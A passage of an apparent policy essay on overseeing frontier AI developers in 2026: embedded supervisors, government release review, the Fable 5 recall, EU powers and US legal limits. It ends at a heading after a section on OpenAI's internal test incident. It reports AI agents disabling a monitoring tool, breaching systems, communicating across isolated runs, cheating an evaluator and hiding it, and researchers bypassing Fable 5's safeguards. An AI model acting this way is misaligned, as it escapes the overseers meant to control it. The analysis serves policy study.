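*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), a personal view by Ajeya Cotra of METR, makes a more general case for starting with access and openness. It argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for anyone to check. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may score well only because it learned to game the test. If Cotra is right, a supervisor who halted a release today would be relying on a judgment that outsiders could hardly examine. METR itself said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited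 anything or provided meaningful oversight.

The redactions are a problem for this defence. Other researchers can't build standards on evidence they never see, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Bank examiners keep their ratings secret too, but they can act on what they know, while an evaluator that can only publish loses some of its power when its report is redacted.

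Publication can also come too late to affect how a company uses its models. METR's judgment on Anthropic's models of 15 July appeared 113 days later. It could not change how the company had used them in the meantime, though it may still have embarrassed Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Later reviews may be quicker, since METR's staff began working inside the company only in October.

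### A supervisor with the power to stop

Julie Andersen Hill raised the central objection in a CNBC report that September, saying that these evaluators, unlike bank examiners, cannot give orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues break this difference into three things the evaluators lack and should have: pay from a source other than the company they check, an escalation process that everyone knows in advance, and the power to stop something as the last step of that process.

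The complaint about pay is fair to Accenture but not to METR, which Anthropic does not pay. The complaint's example is Enron, which paid Arthur Andersen millions to audit accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. The other two complaints apply to both Accenture and METR. Gyges adds that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would replace the evaluators with the resident supervisor described earlier, paid for by a shared fund that an independent body would run. Concerns would go to a named senior person at the company, then the board, then the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Whoever held the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. The power would cover only a short, published list: training runs and releases above set thresholds, and agents outside a sealed test environment.

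The supervisor would also record how long the company took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope the team had fixed in advance. The company would announce beforehand what the review had to settle before the next big step. A growing gap between the two times would show that unanswered questions from one generation were piling up as the next arrived, though it wouldn't prove that a model was dangerous.

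In the case of the model that switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 test runs, an embedded evaluator could see the result, question the engineers and eventually write about it, but the company could still release the model on schedule. Under the proposal, if each step had a limit of five working days, the concern would reach the independent body after two weeks, and a company in a hurry could have released the model by then. The proposal therefore calls for an emergency stop, which the supervisor could impose for a short time and only the independent body could extend. It also calls for a fast appeal for the company and a record of every override, with a name and a reason. The supervisor's decisions not to act would be recorded too, because bank supervisors have often held powers they never used.

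However, a company could still use the same model internally to write code or help train its successor without triggering any of the three stops, as long as the agents stayed inside the test environment and the training run stayed below the threshold. Such use is close to the danger that first worried Amodei.

### Who appoints the supervisor, and what a contract can do

The proposal judges a supervisor's independence by who can fire them and who pays their pension. It gives both roles to an independent body that does not exist yet, so the supervisor's independence depends on who chooses the body's members. If the contributing companies choose them, the companies indirectly control the supervisor. If the president does, the body has the weaknesses of the commission in the Sanders bill. Splitting the appointments so that neither the companies nor the government chose a majority looks safer,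 though the members would still rely on the companies for most of their information. The proposal also calls for fixed terms, outside technical advice and a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at the company. It acknowledges that these measures would reduce the dependence and make it easier to see without ending it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a contract, since companies could sign one without waiting for Congress. It could secure access, pay from the fund, time limits, and a public record of everything the company refused to show. But a contract is much weaker when the company is told to stop. They admit that a company facing a stop over years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract doesn't reach. In the example, a six-week delay costs $300 million in sales, so a company that owed less than that for breaking the contract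 might choose to pay. Courts are also reluctant to enforce damages meant to punish, and the independent body would lose little if a risky model went on sale.

The proposed remedy is for investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business. Cloud providers have the most leverage, because a developer can't train a large model without computing power. But some of the biggest, such as Google and Microsoft, build frontier models or have invested in companies that do, so they would gain or lose if a developer had to stop.

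A company that signed alone would also fall behind its rivals, so the stops would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed. That protects the first to sign, but it lets the others block the arrangement by refusing to join. An agreement among competitors about when each may train a model also raises legal problems. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

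Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that lasting oversight needs a statute with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions. Amodei has moved in the same direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) asks legislators for compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

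Such a law would fix the weakness Gyges identified, because a company could no longer remove its evaluators after a bad report. The speed limits would also give evaluators a rule to check, but somebody would still have to act when they found a violation. Congress could give that job to an agency, which would need enough expertise to understand the report and would have to act before the next training run. Or it could require the work to stop automatically when evaluators found a violation, but that would give six unelected people from a nonprofit the power to halt it.

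## Government review before a model is released

In June 2026, American officials delayed the release of the newest models from two AI developers, although no law provided for government review before release. The officials had no seat on either company's board and no golden share. Release review lets a government veto a single company decision from the outside.

If a model switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 test runs, as in the earlier example, a reviewer could keep the model off the market until the developer explained those runs. But the developer would already have trained the model and might have used it in-house for months. The developer would also still decide alone whom to hire for safety work and whom to dismiss.

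Some of the worst known accidents happened during testing, before release. OpenAI's agents were causing trouble in internal tests in the same weeks that officials were deciding which customers could have its new model, GPT-5.6. By early August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during safety testing, according to Nolan (2026). A reviewer who heard about such a breach could refuse the next release, but the damage would already have happened. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These auditors may see more of what happens before a launch.

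### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump created the main American review process on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. Under the order's wording, this review comes before even a limited launch, although Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes it as a review before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days, or none, without breaking any rule.

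The order gives officials no power to block a release. It cites the president's general authority rather than a particular statute, sets no penalty, and rules out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if a review took too long. The order has no end date. Its scope is narrow, and it might not cover the model in the example, because evading a monitoring tool is a different skill from breaking into a computer network.

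The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The order gave officials 60 days to design the detailed framework, and the White House told reporters they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall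 Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a company is supposed to do if the reviewers find a fault.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic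 With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 was a recall rather than a review before release. The government had already helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Unusually, the order also applied inside the company, barring Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones, from using the models.

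The order had a stated but disputed legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it.

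The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives good reasons to doubt that using a model counts as an export. Users receive answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can collect a model's answers and use them to train a copy. But the rules don't treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an expert could, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument against the order. In a letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had already called the order an apparently "significant new application" of export controls.

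Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Both models were back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings, but it named the models it tested, so others could check the results.

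Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work together on "protocols and standards and releases". Some of this built on existing cooperation, and most of it is probably good for safety. But much of it had little to do with a single flaw in one filter, and Anthropic was negotiating while its best product was off the market.

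### The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. On 26 June, it released the model to around 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

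No law required the delay, and nobody in government cited one. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request and did not want this to become "the long-term default". But it had reason to take the request seriously. Twelve days after the order to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without approval, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware. Lutnick had made a similar phone call to US Steel over Granite City.

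The delay may not have hurt OpenAI much, since some of the 13 days might have passed anyway. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the wider launch. It's harder to say what the government was waiting for. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 fell short of the "critical" cyber level in its own safety rules, while a source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model was "Mythos-like". There was no public standard for deciding whether that resemblance justified holding the model back.

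### Three designs for a permanent system

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains the strictest of three proposals by AI companies and their leaders. Under it, the government could block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe through biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, or automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Developers that broke the rules would face fines tied to their global revenue, with larger fines for repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

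Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this kind of review to the regulation of aircraft. In an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes letting either a government agency or licensed private evaluators do the testing, and letting the government block or reverse a release. He also asks for protection against political favouritism. "Significant risk" would be easier to prove than the likely harm in the 2026 banking rule, so an official might be able to hold back the model in the example, but would still have to decide how much 3 runs in 200 matter.

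OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes that CAISI's evaluation be compulsory for the most capable models but that CAISI have no power to approve or block them. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would decide what to do and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. An administration could therefore weaken the reviews just by leaving CAISI short of staff.

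Under OpenAI's plan, certified outside assessors would periodically examine highly capable models in internal use, security, and progress towards AI that improves itself, which goes further into the company than a release review normally does. Anthropic's plan also includes regular risk reports and security across the whole development environment, so the two plans differ less in what the government would learn than in how it could respond.

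In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join and fund it, and it can fine or expel them and bar individual brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

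Unlike the Sanders bill, FINRA gives the public seats on the regulator's own board. Its bylaws require governors from outside the brokerage industry to outnumber industry governors. In that role, these public governors owe no duty of loyalty to any firm they regulate, and the rules they approve bind all the firms. They see much less of any one firm than its directors do, so they depend on FINRA's examiners for information.

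FINRA's design would need changes to work for AI. FINRA mostly approves firms and individuals, not each investment they sell, so a close copy would be better at punishing a careless developer than at reviewing an AI model before launch. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its funding. If ten AI developers split the costs of such a body equally, expelling one would remove a tenth of its budget.

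### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe, including American ones. These companies don't need approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can demand documents and, if those aren't enough or it suspects a serious risk across the EU, evaluate the model itself. It can then request that the company comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

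The EU AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 computing operations. This can give officials early warning of a large training run, but it doesn't give them the power to forbid it.

| System | Who reviews | Who can block a release | Standard |
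|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | The NSA and other federal agencies | Nobody, formally | Classified cyber tests |
| Anthropic's proposal | An agency or licensed evaluators | The government | Significant risk of catastrophe in four areas |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | None for blocking; CAISI only recommends changes |
| A body modelled on FINRA | Its own examiners | Depends on the law that sets it up | Its own rules, under federal oversight |
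| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | Breach of the Act or a serious risk across the EU |

### Secret rules and emergencies

In June, officials gained a veto that no statute had clearly granted. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning old powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear officials could favour some companies and leave the others without legal recourse. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration and co-author of the paper on regulating AI companies like banks, also objected to the lack of consistent rules. Nolan reports a worry that the secret framework may give the companies that helped shape it a head start. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not learn the criteria or the names of the trusted partners.

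Some secrecy is reasonable because developers could train models to pass published cyber tests, and attackers might learn from them what to try. But the order requires only the testing process to be classified. Officials could publish the deadlines, the name of the person who decides and the appeal process without revealing the tests.

The better defence of informal power is that it is fast. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic's launch, sooner than any legislature could have. If the Amazon report had shown an easy way to use Fable 5 against hospitals, people might have died each day a hearing went on. This justifies acting quickly, but not leaving the order in force for 18 days without a published explanation, especially when testers could check within days whether weaker models had the same flaw.

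Bank regulators can issue a temporary order before a hearing, and an AI law could allow something similar. It might let an agency stop a release immediately for ten days if the agency gave the developer its evidence in writing. The agency would then have to persuade an independent panel to extend the stop. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend the Fable 5 order by 22 June. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

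Ten days might be too short for a harder case. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks working through the Amazon report, and officials facing an uncooperative developer would need longer. The panel would therefore have to be willing to grant extensions. A deadline also wouldn't stop an official from phoning a chief executive to ask for a voluntary delay.

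## Limits set by United States law

In June 2026 officials delayed AI models with phone calls, requests and a disputed export order. A law that forced AI developers to accept government directors or vetoes would at least be public, but the companies would almost certainly challenge it in court. Such a law would have little direct precedent, because Congress has usually put directors on the boards of companies it helped to create, such as Comsat, whose investors knew about those directors when they bought shares.

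### Taking shares and calling it a tax

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, including shares. Porcaro (2026) notes in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the clause puts hardly any other limit on what the government can seize.

The closest modern case is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal committee could order raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to support prices, and in one season it demanded 47%. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking. It rejected the argument that growers had accepted the rule by choosing to sell raisins, because selling a lawful product is not a special benefit from the government. By the same reasoning, Congress probably couldn't demand half of a company's shares in return for permission to sell AI models.

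The Sanders bill, S. 4825, is designed to avoid this problem by making the transfer an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity", as American Action Forum explains. A tax is not normally a taking. A 1918 law provides a partial precedent. It taxed corporations $1 for every $1,000 of their stock's value, and the Supreme Court treated this as a tax on doing business. But the Sanders bill would take $500 of every $1,000, along with the votes, and would override each company's own rules on issuing new shares to pay the tax.

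The Sanders tax looks a lot like a seizure because nobody can pay it in money. Calling it a tax would not settle whether it is a taking, because the Supreme Court has found a taking in a tax case. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), a county had sold a woman's $40,000 flat over a $15,000 tax debt and kept the difference. Judges might also decide that the Sanders tax falls on property instead of business activity. Congress would then have to divide it among the states by population, which is unworkable when most of the companies are in California.

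Congress could avoid the dispute by taxing in cash or paying for the shares. But a cash tax would not give the government board seats, and buying half the shares of the leading AI companies would cost trillions of dollars.

A law that required companies to accept one government director, but not to give the government shares, would be easier to defend. Shareholders would lose the power to fill one seat of perhaps nine. Courts judge such rules mainly by their economic effect and by what investors could reasonably expect, and shareholders would struggle to prove a large loss from a director the others could outvote.

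States face an additional limit because the Constitution forbids them to impair contracts. In 1816 New Hampshire added nine trustees to Dartmouth College's board of 12, had the governor and his council appoint them, and created a board of overseers with a veto. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1819 because the college's charter was a contract. States responded by reserving the right to change company charters, as Delaware's law does. Delaware could therefore probably require a public director at AI companies registered there, but the companies could move their registration to Nevada or Texas.

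### The price of two Anthropic shares

Porcaro argues that the government might be able to seize control of an AI company cheaply. If an ordinary company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, seizing them all costs about $200 million, and a controlling 51% costs $102 million. At Anthropic, voting power is almost completely separate from economic ownership. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's share and the founders' special share together carry the power to elect the whole board, but neither has any claim on the company's economic value. Porcaro thinks compensation for those two shares might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking when it went public.

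The case law gives this argument some support. Compensation depends on what the owner loses, not on what the government gains. In Washington State, interest on client money that lawyers and similar agents held briefly went to legal aid. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that the state owed the clients nothing, because they could not have earned any net interest themselves. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, so they would lose almost no money. The founders have a better claim because buyers pay extra for control. If control were worth even 10% of $1.4 trillion, the government would owe $140 billion.

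The remaining shareholders would say that the government had taken value from them too. Porcaro considers this claim surprisingly weak, because a public benefit corporation may put its mission ahead of profit and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the trust might act against shareholders' interests. But investors accepted that risk from trustees chosen to serve Anthropic's mission, not from an administration with its own aims, and a court might well treat the two differently.

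The president would probably also need authorization from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without it. A government that owned both shares could still lose the engineers, as OpenAI's board nearly did in 2023.

### When a company becomes part of the government

The First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies. Amtrak, the passenger railway, refused to display a billboard by the artist Michael Lebron that attacked the Coors brewing family's politics. The law that set up Amtrak stated that it was not a government agency, but in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that it was part of the government for purposes of constitutional rights. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue public goals, and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority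 of its directors, with the president appointing six of the nine.

A government with one or two of nine seats falls well short of that test, as the federal government did at Comsat with three of 15. An even split, such as five of ten, also falls short on its face. But if the government chose a chair with a casting vote, a court could reasonably treat its half of the seats as a majority.

A permanent government majority is much riskier. Investors created today's AI developers under ordinary Delaware law, which counts against treating them like Amtrak. But S. 4825 would give them public goals by statute, and the stake it creates would have no end date. Duration matters a lot. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that Fannie Mae had remained private under its regulator's control because that control was temporary, even though nobody knew when it would end.

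If a court treated an AI developer as part of the government, the developer's safety work could suffer. The developer might violate a user's right to free speech if its chatbot refused to write an extremist pamphlet, and scanning conversations for signs of a planned attack could count as a government search. Congress can avoid these problems by giving the government fewer than half the board seats or by setting a date when government control ends. A veto also avoids most of them because the company stays private, although an official who refuses consent is acting for the government and must respect the Constitution.

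### A commission the president can dismiss

S. 4825 would protect its commissioners from dismissal without cause, in the same words as the law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and antitrust agency. On 29 June 2026, 11 days after Sanders introduced the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's protection was unconstitutional. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members in 2025 because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it.

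The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that similar protections at dozens of agencies now appear to be on "precarious legal footing". The Court did not fully define executive power, so supporters of an AI commission could argue that voting shares is not an exercise of it, because any investor does the same. They could also cite *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, in which the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition".

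Neither argument looks strong. The commission would have to use its votes to pursue public goals even against the companies' financial interests, which resembles enforcing a law more than investing. The Federal Reserve's tradition goes back to the first national banks, and at the Second Bank of the United States the president lacked power only over the directors chosen by private shareholders.

*Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) suggests what a court would do with the bill. The case concerned the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members, and only for good cause. The Supreme Court assumed that the president could in turn remove that agency's commissioners only for cause, and it held that two layers of protection were unconstitutional. It struck out the board members'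 protection and left the board running. If judges did the same to S. 4825, the bill's commission would keep half of every leading AI company and the president could replace its members at will, which is nearly the opposite of what the sponsor wants.

Appointments raise smaller problems. The president would have to choose commissioners from lists written by congressional leaders, but the Constitution gives Congress no role in choosing such officials beyond the Senate's consent. Congress could make the lists advisory instead. A court might also decide that the commission's board representatives are federal officials. Under *Free Enterprise Fund*, a commission can appoint lesser officials if it is a department in its own right. Because the AI fund would be part of the Treasury, the bill should state that the commission is separate from the Treasury.

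The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still limit presidential control by requiring a quorum or a supermajority. Suppose the AI commission had seven members and needed five votes to act. No party may hold more than four seats, so the president's party would need at least one vote from outside it. If the president fired the other three members, the remaining four could not act. The five-vote rule would therefore prevent a president from using the commission against a disfavoured company, but it would also let a president who wanted no oversight end it by firing three members.

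### Threats, speech and Anthropic's lawsuits

The First Amendment limits informal pressure as well as formal orders. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, was unlawful. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not threaten a third party to suppress the group's speech.

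A government director or reviewer who hinted that approval would come sooner if a model's answers were more favorable to the president would be taking a similar risk. But the rule protects speech, and a phone call asking a company to delay a model for testing may not involve speech. Courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as its developer's own expression. Even a clear violation can go unpunished. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time of the events.

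Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, shows how hard it can be to separate speech from business. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused publicly. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

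Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The limits had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance. The four-page memo justifying the label contained a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the claim that a contract dispute involves no speech.

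A month later the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a separate label the department had issued under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the two judges in the majority, who found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. They also held that a company can be a risk because it might "manipulate" its product, whatever its motives, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered sabotage and deceit, not a supplier that openly enforced its terms.

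On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the ruling stands, an administration could try to get a board seat without a new law by making the seat a condition of defence contracts. A company that refused would find it harder to prove that the government had punished its speech. The department would still need a security reason to exclude the company from the supply chain, but it could cite the company's shaping of its models through training, which nearly every AI developer does. An administration might therefore get further with a contract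 than with a statute, at least with companies that need its business.

### One agency on every board

The Clayton Act bars one person from being a director of two competitors, and this ban may apply to the Sanders bill's commission even if the commission sends different people to each board. Antitrust officials have argued that an investment firm with different representatives on rival boards is itself one "person" serving on both. On that view, the commission would be a director of every leading AI developer.

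A federal commission has a good defense, though, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, is not a "person" that can be sued under the antitrust laws. Congress could also write an exemption, since the ban is an ordinary statute. This makes the ban the easiest of the legal obstacles to remove.

The companies themselves would be at greater legal risk. If the commission's representatives persuaded two developers to hold back their models for six weeks, a court could decide that the developers had in effect agreed on the delay through them, and customers could then sue for three times their losses. A public rule requiring both developers to wait would be safer because neither would have agreed to anything with the other, but an agency doesn't need a seat on either board to issue such a rule.

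### From easiest to hardest

If Congress made each power compulsory, the legal difficulty would probably increase in this order:

1. A supervisor on site. The law would take no shares or votes, and the Supreme Court said in 2021 that health and safety inspections are generally not takings. Some searches might need a warrant or a chance to object first, and the president would control the supervisor's agency, but neither problem would defeat a carefully written law.
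2. Release review. Congress already requires approval for drugs, but a developer could argue that blocking a model is censorship before publication, which courts rarely allow. A narrow test of dangerous capabilities, a short deadline and quick court review would help.
3. A veto over listed decisions. Where the list covers releases, this is close to release review. It becomes harder to defend as the list grows to include ordinary business decisions, because shareholders could argue that the government had taken control without paying. A veto that a company grants by contract avoids much of this, unless officials coerced the company into signing.
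4. One or two government directors. Shareholders would lose little, but the courts would have almost no precedent for forcing a director on an existing private company, and the president could probably replace that director at will.
5. Half the shares and a possible majority of the board. Judges would have to accept an unprecedented tax, and a permanent majority could turn the company into part of the government. The commission's independence from the president would probably not survive.

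## Three decisions of 2026 tested against each power

A power that is easy to defend in court can still fail if its holder learns of a problem too late or does not want to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and stop it "while intervention can still alter the outcome". This section applies that definition to three decisions from 2026. OpenAI kept running internal tests in which its agents were breaking out, it later dismissed three safety researchers, and Anthropic postponed a training run.

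Apart from the informal release reviews in June, no official held any of the four powers at either company, so the tests below are judgements about what would probably have happened. In these tests, a minority seat means one or two directors out of nine, a veto covers a published list of decisions including large training runs and releases, and the supervisor works at every leading developer.

### OpenAI's internal tests

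The break-in at Hugging Face is the subject of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts working under a United Nations mandate. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, communicated between test runs that should have stayed separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

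OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only in July. The public had to wait until 26 August for OpenAI's report, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) noted that many of the report's details were new.

A government director who relied on board papers would almost certainly have known less than the engineers. A veto holder would have had nothing to refuse, because continuing a test does not require consent. A better list of decisions that need consent might include restarting tests after agents escape their limits. An official could then have intervened in early July, when OpenAI resumed testing three days after agents had crashed a server, but only if the company had recognised the crash as an escape.

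A supervisor could have read the network logs in May, but whether they would have understood the logs depends partly on what went wrong, which people still dispute. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, gives overlooked cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson but treats training that can lead agents to adopt their own goals as the graver concern. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects the company's liability. If security lapses were the main cause, an ordinary computer-security examiner had a fair chance of finding them. The chance was lower if the agents' concealment mattered more, and it will shrink as agents improve.

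*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) offers some evidence of what outsiders can do once they are inside a company. In it, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported on their work for METR after a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. But they arrived after everyone knew there was an incident to investigate, and they covered only 26 June to 13 July, so their work doesn't show whether a newcomer would have spotted the problem in May.

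The supervisor's clearest advantage is that it can compare companies. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A supervisor puzzled by the traffic at OpenAI could have asked Anthropic for that search months earlier. The UN panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

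A supervisor at OpenAI who saw the traffic would probably have demanded an explanation in May, but might well have let the tests continue until July. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners left serious findings unresolved for more than a year, and their evidence was much clearer than odd traffic.

Release review comes out worst, because a reviewer could at most have held up OpenAI's next model after the break-in.

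### The three dismissals

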